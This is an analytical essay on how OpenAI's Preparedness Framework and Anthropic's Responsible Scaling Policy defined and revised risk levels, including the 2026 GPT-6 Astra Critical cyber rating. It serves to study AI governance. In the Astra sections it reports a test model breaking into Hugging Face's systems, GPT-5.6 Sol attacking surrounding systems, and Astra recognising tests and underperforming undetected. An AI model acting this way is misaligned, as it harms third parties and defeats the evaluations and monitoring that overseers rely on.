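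Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy were too high in the beta. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version, but OpenAI did so only for cybersecurity.

Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on how hard the developer tries to bring out its abilities. In the beta, OpenAI promised to run the dangerous-capability tests on models fine-tuned for misuse. In version 2, it says it will test a version that almost never refuses, and it mentions fine-tuning only as an example, for models whose weights it plans to release. Further training can bring out abilities that don't appear in a model that simply complies with requests, so the same model could rate lower under the new procedure even with the threshold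 unchanged. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), though he was happy overall to see an update. OpenAI didn't highlight the testing change, according to a comment under Stein-Perlman's review. The change log's twelve entries also leave out the biology clause that OpenAI moved from Critical to High, and Mowshowitz warns his readers not to rely on the log.

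### What a rating now requires

Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's new rules for High models "a rather large retreat on the commitments", but a few lines later says that there is no functional change. The beta's persuasion scenario supports the second claim. The change is that OpenAI now says openly that ordinary safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks, will probably be enough. Mowshowitz doubts this, especially for models well above the High threshold, because nobody knows how to make such defences robust.

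The requirements also differ by area, which they did not in the beta. In biology, a High model needs security controls and defences against misuse. In self-improvement, the table of requirements lists only security controls. Under the beta, a model that was High in autonomy had to come down to Medium before OpenAI could deploy it. In version 2, OpenAI makes a general promise to minimize the associated risk before deploying any High model, but doesn't specify what that would involve for self-improvement. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI would be willing to sell public access to anything short of a superhuman AI researcher, though he expects it would keep such a model from its competitors for ordinary business reasons.

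OpenAI tightened its requirements for cybersecurity. The beta's one sentence on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend) applied only at Critical. Version 2 requires safeguards against a misaligned model when OpenAI uses a High cyber model at large scale internally. This makes sense because a model that can break into hardened systems could also break into OpenAI's. Stein-Perlman considers the change a real improvement.

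Stein-Perlman's main objection is that OpenAI never says how sure it has to be that the safeguards work. The standard for High is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which he says could be the standard for any level of danger. For misalignment, OpenAI lists five claims, such as that the model consistently follows instructions or that it can't act without oversight, and it must establish at least one of them for each route to harm. Some of the suggested evidence is behavioural, such as the absence of serious problems with earlier models. Stein-Perlman replies that a model trying to subvert its safeguards could misbehave so rarely that no test would catch it. He also finds the thresholds vague. It isn't clear whether a model is High in biology if it enables one novice in ten thousand to make a weapon, or only if it enables all of them.

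In OpenAI's defence, the beta was no more precise about novices, and its sample test results had letters in place of percentages. OpenAI also describes its safeguards as illustrations, many of which need further research, and a company that set exact standards in 2025 would have been guessing at several of them. That excuses the missing numbers but not the unclear wording about when a requirement applies, which caused the trouble.

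In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI answered that the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected the group's reading but accepted that its wording was "ambiguous".

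Both readings have some basis in the text. The column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment without conditions, but the phrase about long-range autonomy appears in the next column, which describes the risks. Ten months earlier, Stein-Perlman had written in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, but that "it's not clear". The dispute was still going on in July 2026, when safety experts again questioned OpenAI's compliance with the same requirement, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). This disagreement is probably the best evidence for the vagueness objection, because a level is meant to establish in advance what a developer must do, and OpenAI decided this while releasing the model.

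### When a rival releases first

Version 2 also added the marginal-risk clause, under which a competitor's unprotected release can justify weaker safeguards at OpenAI. For example, if a rival released a free, downloadable model with High biological capability and no safeguards, an attacker who was refused help by OpenAI's model could use the rival's instead. OpenAI's refusals would then prevent less harm than before but still hinder honest biologists.

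Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus said the clause showed that nothing OpenAI says about safety is "carved in stone". Two of the framework's sterner reviewers view the clause more favorably. Stein-Perlman approves of it, partly because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Mowshowitz likes the requirement that OpenAI publicly acknowledge any adjustment, and wants it to name the other company too. He also points out that two companies could each claim that the other was the reckless one. To prevent this, he would let a company relax its safeguards only if its model is no more capable than the rival's and a trusted third party confirms that its protections include everything the rival has and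 more.

His condition about capability addresses a weakness in using levels for this purpose. The argument for the clause works only if the rival's model is about as capable as OpenAI's. But High in biology covers everything from a model that can only just help a novice to one just short of Critical, and OpenAI widened that range in 2025 when it moved the criterion on untrained people down into it. A rival's barely High model could therefore trigger the clause for a much stronger OpenAI model, and the level wouldn't show the difference because both would be rated High. OpenAI would still have to judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and if it assessed a much stronger model honestly, it should find that they would.

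The marginal-risk clause may also matter less than its critics and defenders assume. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI lists the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor its Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. Unlike the clause, that passage doesn't require OpenAI to make a public acknowledgement or promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI could apparently give some weight to a competitor's careless release in an ordinary decision without invoking the clause.

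### Why persuasion left

The beta rated persuasion on the same four levels as its other risk categories. A model rated High could be as persuasive as someone who could change opinion across a country, and one rated Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. By April 2025 OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Version 2 dropped the category. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society. It said it would handle the rest through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework's purpose is "to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it is only part of the company's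 safety work.

Outside experts disagreed more about the removal of persuasion than about the levels. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the decision ignored children and people in authoritarian states. But an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought it was reasonable to use the terms of service to deal with persuasion, which is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack. Stein-Perlman also thought the removal was right, though he was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception by models.

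OpenAI's reasons are good for persuasion at Medium but much weaker at Critical, the top level. A model that writes like a competent columnist is a problem for election officials and newspapers, and the harm it does is gradual. But in 2023 OpenAI described Critical persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which sounds like severe harm. Mowshowitz argues that society could not adapt to such a model even with warning. OpenAI's criteria require a harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and he thinks persuasion could be impossible to remedy because the model might persuade people not to try. Such a model could presumably also persuade its testers that it wasn't Critical.

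OpenAI could have kept persuasion's High and Critical levels while deleting Medium, as it did in cybersecurity. If it thought persuasion was too hard to measure, it could have made it a research category, as it did with capabilities it could not yet measure rigorously. It did neither, and it didn't explain why it ruled out a research category. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their models were "inching up" on them. Her description fits persuasion, where OpenAI's models had reached Medium but not High, though this doesn't show that OpenAI dropped persuasion for that reason. In May 2026, OpenAI set tiers for a related risk, "harmful manipulation", in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework.

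Mowshowitz also objects to the removal of the "unknown unknowns" row, because OpenAI's only remaining plan for an unidentified danger is to revise the framework after someone identifies it. Stein-Perlman is glad the row is gone. He says it never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it.

### Whether the framework guarantees anything

Coggins and colleagues ask whether version 2 obliges OpenAI to do anything at all. They use affordance theory, which describes what an object makes easy or hard to do. On their scale, a document can allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and people can find a way around anything short of a demand. They find that the provisions for OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee request testing and safeguards but don't demand them. The chief executive appoints the advisory group and can decide without it, and nothing forces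 the board to reverse a bad decision. They also compare the framework with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk and find that OpenAI asks for systematic testing in only three, and for only some of the risks within those.

Much of this is true of any voluntary policy. Coggins and colleagues say that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no company document could require anything. Their method therefore can't distinguish a strict framework from a lax one or show that version 2 is worse than the beta. The beta already made the chief executive the default decision-maker, and it contains nearly the same sentence as version 2 denying the advisory group the power to "filibuster". The catalogue of risks includes unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on catastrophes could reasonably leave to others. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge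 that they examined only one framework and three of the parties it affects.

They are still right that someone outside OpenAI can't rely on the levels alone, because one person at OpenAI can set the resources for testing, accept or reject the advice, and approve changes to the definitions. Mowshowitz reaches the same view without using their theory. He expects OpenAI's leadership to do what it wants, and gives the company some credit for not pretending otherwise in the document.

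In 2025, OpenAI weakened a promise that could have made the ratings more reliable. In the beta, OpenAI said that qualified, independent third parties would audit the scorecard's tests by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. Under version 2, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if they are available and it deems that a deployment warrants them. Stein-Perlman calls the new wording "weaker but more honest" because, he says, OpenAI had never kept the original promise.

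## What happened when a model reached OpenAI's top level?

When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, none of its models had reached the Critical level. If one did, OpenAI planned to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. It also said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

The rule strictly requires a halt in development, but OpenAI decides for itself when it has specified the standard that ends the halt. It didn't promise to publish the standard or to have anyone else approve it. It also didn't say whether the halt covers only the model in question or its planned successors too. The rule applies only to a model that has *reached* Critical. If OpenAI merely forecasts that a model will get there, development can continue with extra safeguards.

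### From first doubt to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day and paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

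OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. Earlier that summer, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a different unreleased model, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the model, because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

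On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework.

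OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after first announcing its doubts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

Whether OpenAI kept to its stop rule depends on when the rule began to apply. For most of August, OpenAI's position was only that it couldn't rule Critical out, and by the time it confirmed the rating, it considered the safeguards ready. If the rule applied only once the rating was confirmed, OpenAI complied without having to halt development. A stricter reader could say that OpenAI was treating Astra as possibly Critical from 7 August, and that because a precautionary rating normally brings the full requirements of the level,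 all of Astra's development should have stopped until OpenAI had a standard. OpenAI paused much of it, but not all, and it restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before announcing the rating.

The stricter reading is closer to the purpose of the rule, because otherwise a company could avoid any halt by leaving the rating undecided until its safeguards were finished. The rule wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from delaying the rating for this reason, though there is no sign that it did so, and the expert tests took time.

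### How far Astra was ahead

Even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. This is OpenAI's most striking result but one of its weaker pieces of evidence. The company thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had probably seen some old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that first became public between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, its High-rated predecessor, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

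The evidence from real targets is stronger. OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of a hardened operating system. Experts supervised it but offered no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

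OpenAI also had Irregular, a security company, test the model. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so the difficulty grades below the top one, Elite, may not mean much. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

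That last finding is hard to reconcile with the threshold, which requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or new attack strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have got better results because it let Astra direct up to 64 helper agents. Two systems are not obviously "many", though Irregular's list of successes, which includes flaws in phones and a widely used cloud database, adds some breadth. The numbers alone would not have settled the rating, so OpenAI had to use judgment. Its judgment is believable because it had little to gain from rating its own product too high.

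The UK's AI Security Institute published an outside check on 1 December, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It tested both Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that specialists had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, broke in on all 12 attempts, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

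The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The results therefore can't show how well a customer using the public product could attack a defended company. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, the conditions don't explain why it never got into the network.

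| What the model had to do | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Carry out long attacks with many steps | Irregular | 27% on average | 59% on average |
| Analyse programs without their source code, within four tries | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Break software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
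| Break into the simulated company network | AI Security Institute | None | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Astra did better in every row, but by very different margins. It succeeded about twice as often on long attacks as a model rated one level lower, and on the simulated network the difference was total. This is about the best public evidence on whether the boundary between High and Critical separated models that really differ.

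### What the rating changed

The boundary also separated Astra from other models of its generation. On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper ones, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High in cybersecurity. It gave them the safeguards it had already built for GPT-5.6. If OpenAI's scale had ended at High, Astra, Sol and Luna would all have had the same label.

Some of what OpenAI did for Astra clearly followed from the possible Critical rating. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all uses of Astra that involved tools, whereas its earlier requirement had covered only training and evaluation. This monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI also applied its strictest security to work on Astra and on other models with cyber capabilities, and many research projects had to wait until they met the new standard. After release, it extended similar monitoring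 to customers' use of Astra, to catch harmful actions that the model might take without being asked.

Other changes are harder to attribute to the top level. At launch, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate an attack under ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledged to Axios that it would block some honest defensive work. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, were 5% and 90%, so on this measure ordinary customers faced nearly the same limits at both levels.

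Resistance to jailbreaks improved in a similar way. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests in a set designed to trick earlier models, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna, which is rated only High, refused 87.5%, so most of the gain probably came from better training across the generation.

The Critical level probably explains the specific controls on Astra and part of the delay to its release, but it doesn't explain the whole slowdown. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune. But its 1 September announcement said that the two-week training pause came after the break-in and was meant to make its training systems more secure. OpenAI had never rated the model that caused the break-in Critical. A member of its technical staff had also told a security conference, in the same week as the first Astra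 announcement, that the company was "consciously slowing down research", Axios reported.

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra, which has the higher capability rating, never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. Astra also seems to recognize tests more often. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of cases, against 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

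Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, though OpenAI has seen this mostly in tests where it instructs the model to evade monitoring. This result is more troubling for the ratings themselves because developers base levels largely on test scores, and a model that underperformed on its own initiative could receive too low a level.

### Rules written after the model arrived

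OpenAI had almost sixteen months between version 2 and its first doubts about Astra to decide what a Critical model would need. For the last six months of that period, it was already treating released models as High in cybersecurity, so it knew Critical was next. It didn't update the framework in that time, although it had expected to. It announced the rewrite eleven days after it had failed to rule out Critical.

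The closest thing to a public Critical standard is a short passage in the announcement of 1 September. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra's help, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, during development and after release. OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders could not read the standard before the verdict was public.

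A good standard would have been hard to write much earlier. Engineers can test safeguards properly only on a model that exists, and in April 2025 OpenAI did not yet have the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in. A detailed list written that year might have required the wrong things. The stop rule was a reasonable substitute because it at least called for delay, and OpenAI did delay both training and release.

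But people who write a standard for a finished model know which model has to pass and roughly what each week of delay costs. Setting rules in advance has the advantage that nobody yet knows whom they will hurt. OpenAI could have kept some of that advantage by settling a few general points before it knew what Astra could do, such as who outside the company must test a Critical model's safeguards, or how much effort a jailbreak must take.

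Version 2 was also less strict about releasing Critical models than "halt" suggests. It never ruled out releasing them, and when Astra reached Critical, OpenAI applied the same release test as for High, with identical wording.

### Nothing above Critical

On 17 November, eleven weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the company's "go-to model for everyday work". Only one of the three models in the September generation had been rated Critical, but by November the cyber rating no longer distinguished OpenAI's flagship from its everyday model. By the measure applied to labels earlier, the cyber ratings carried 0.92 bits of information at the September launch and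 none at the November launch.

Two launches are too few to establish a trend, and both November ratings may be correct. The two models' ratings still differ in self-improvement, where OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. In cybersecurity, though, OpenAI has no higher level left to assign, and the tests are also reaching their limits. ExploitBench can't measure improvement beyond 100%, and success rates on the simulated network did not distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, since neither failed a completed run.

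A more dangerous successor to Astra would not be approved automatically. Under version 2, OpenAI's advisory group has to consider a model's capability when deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it can find that Astra's safeguards are not enough for a model that is much better at hacking. But OpenAI has no published threshold that such a model would cross, so there is no second halt for it to trigger. The model's system card would show the same risk level as that of an everyday model released a year before.

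The stop rule still matters in the other two areas, where OpenAI has not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI failed to publish a standard for cybersecurity before a model reached the threshold, but it could still do so for biology, where it has started earlier. It is developing four scenarios of Critical biological risk, has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, and is considering a growing list of safeguards.

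The announced rewrite could fill the gap above Critical, but OpenAI hasn't said that it will. It has said only that the new framework would unify its safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect the capabilities of future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the need for a rewrite to models approaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023. By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published a successor to version 2, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still uses High and Critical.

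On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of line. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a continuous number, so it has no top level and could rank two models that are both Critical. But it measures general ability, so a model could predict text no better than its predecessor and still be much better at breaking into networks.

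Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, presumably because that training can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI had paused this kind of training in August because it wasn't sure it could do it safely.

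## How has Anthropic redrawn its AI Safety Levels?

Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, modeling them on the biosafety levels that set precautions for handling dangerous organisms in laboratories. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a system trained only to play chess. ASL-2 was for models, including Anthropic's own Claude 2, with early signs of dangerous capabilities that were still too unreliable to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. Anthropic left the definitions of ASL-4 and above for later.

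Officially, an AI Safety Level (ASL) was a set of safeguards, but Anthropic found it "colloquially useful" to call a model ASL-3 if it needed ASL-3 safeguards. The same number therefore described both a model and its safeguards, and it covered every kind of danger. For example, a model that could help a terrorist and one that could copy itself to another server would both have been ASL-3.

Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, and to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it".

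### Capabilities and safeguards come apart

In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models. Instead, it described dangerous abilities in Capability Thresholds and attached Required Safeguards to each one. A threshold could require better protection against theft without requiring stricter limits on customers. Readers could also learn which capability had caused an upgrade, which they could not tell from a single number for the whole model.

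In the same revision, Anthropic made the thresholds harder for outsiders to check. In 2023, a model reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it had a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" in version 2.0, which leads to more testing rather than stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that such abilities didn't need ASL-3 protection.

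Anthropic also dropped a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The buffer was meant to make the tests give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that in one risk area it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques.

Since version 2.0, Anthropic has had to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold, whereas it previously relied on tests fixed in advance. This is stricter in that missing evidence now counts against the model, but looser in that Anthropic decides what makes a good argument.

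*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a review of the 2024 policy, objects that the policy's scope has narrowed. The 2023 policy covered "containment", including the danger of a model copying itself out of the company, while the 2024 policy covers only security against theft. The reviewer finds nothing in the new version about models escaping or scheming, apart from a brief remark on autonomous replication, but concedes that the old ASL-3 hardly dealt with escape either.

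### The splits of March 2025

Anthropic subdivided its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). It previously had one threshold for CBRN weapons, the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them. It kept this threshold as CBRN-3 and added a higher one, CBRN-4, for the ability to "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs".

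For AI research, Anthropic had added a threshold in 2024 for systems that, in the changelog's words, "can significantly advance AI development". In version 2.1 it separated this into two:

- A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company.
- A model reaches AI R&D-5 if it can "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

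The appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines some of these phrases more exactly. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. It reaches AI R&D-5 if AI progresses as much in one year as it would in two at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that pace at 35-fold a year by multiplying the growth from computing power (4.2-fold), better algorithms (2.8-fold) and improvements after the main training (3-fold). The threshold is therefore about 1,000-fold in one year.

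CBRN-4 was a new top level, so it couldn't be used to distinguish between models until one came close to it. The split in AI research was more likely to be useful soon, because automating a junior researcher is much easier than doubling the pace of the field. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to provide ASL-3 security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop theft by states.

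Version 2.1 also withdrew the promise to define the next level in advance. Anthropic explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That is a fair criticism of the original levels, since there's no reason why AI should gain the abilities to build a new virus and to automate a laboratory at the same time. But Anthropic would soon have had to fulfill the promise, because it first needed ASL-3 within two months. It had fulfilled about half of the promise by describing capabilities beyond ASL-3, in CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, but it left the ASL-4 safeguards for "a future update".

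### ASL-3 without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4, without having shown that the model could do what CBRN-3 describes. Under version 2.2, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" unless it could make an adequate case for keeping the model at ASL-2. To make that case, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful help from a version without safety training, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of tests.

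Anthropic had foreseen that this might happen often. In a footnote, it expected there could be a long period in which it couldn't show that models were close to a threshold but couldn't rule out the risk either. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision.

Anthropic had to confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model was far enough below the capability thresholds for which ASL-3 safeguards would be inadequate. A reader could therefore infer from the ASL-3 label that the model was probably below the CBRN-4 threshold, but not that it had reached the CBRN-3 threshold.

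Anthropic also kept the ASL-3 label while narrowing what it required, in the same month it first used the level. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, when all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2. It removed "sophisticated" insiders from the people ASL-3 security must stop, meaning staff who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. This is plausible, but an insider who stole the weights and published them would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

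### Where the ladder stops

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (24 February 2026) completely rewrites the policy and keeps the ASLs only as names for existing protections. Anthropic still commits to "ASL-3 protections", but there is no ASL-4. For more capable future models, it considers a list of required controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

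Four thresholds remain, and for each one Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the table, SL4 is a security standard from the research organization RAND that would protect model weights against theft by states.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
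| Helping expert teams make new ones | Apply protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with SL4 security |
| Opportunities for sabotage with high stakes | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | Argue strongly that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
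| Automating research in key fields | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment and safeguards, and publish externally reviewed reports | Defend against states and against malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophe by themselves |

The two weapons thresholds now differ much less in what Anthropic must do. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected the higher threshold, CBRN-4, to require a new set of ASL-4 safeguards. Under version 3.0, crossing the higher threshold extends ASL-3-strength protection to more uses. Anthropic also made that threshold harder to reach. CBRN-4 included speeding up existing weapons programmes, but the new wording covers only weapons that could cause damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

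Without explaining why, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. Anthropic still has no threshold for cybersecurity, where OpenAI's top level separated Astra from two other models of its generation.

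Of the thresholds dropped in version 3.0, AI R&D-4 was the most useful for telling models apart. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold. Under the old rules, if Anthropic couldn't rule this out for its next model, it would have had to treat that model as having crossed it. The only AI R&D threshold in version 3.0 is the much higher one for dramatic acceleration.

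In practice this may have reduced protection only a little. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, and it had begun writing reports on its models' sabotage risk without waiting for a model to reach AI R&D-4. The new sabotage threshold covers similar dangers and is lower in one respect, since a model reaches it once sabotage with grave consequences is merely "plausible". Whether a model reaches it also depends on how much people rely on the model and what it can access, so Anthropic could push a model over the threshold just by giving it more permissions. That makes sense for a measure of risk, but readers learn less about the model itself from whether it has reached the threshold.

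### Why Anthropic gave up on higher levels

Anthropic first explains that its thresholds proved more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick and easy tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't argue strongly that the risk is high either. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it could reasonably assume the worst and spend its own money on safeguards, so the levels still worked as triggers inside the company. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. Such doubt is a weak reason for a government to restrict everyone else, and precautionary ratings therefore undermined the levels as public evidence.

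Anthropic gave two other reasons, neither related to measurement: the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels. RAND considers SL5, the standard above SL4, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Better tests could shrink the zone of ambiguity, but they would not make the requirements easier to meet.

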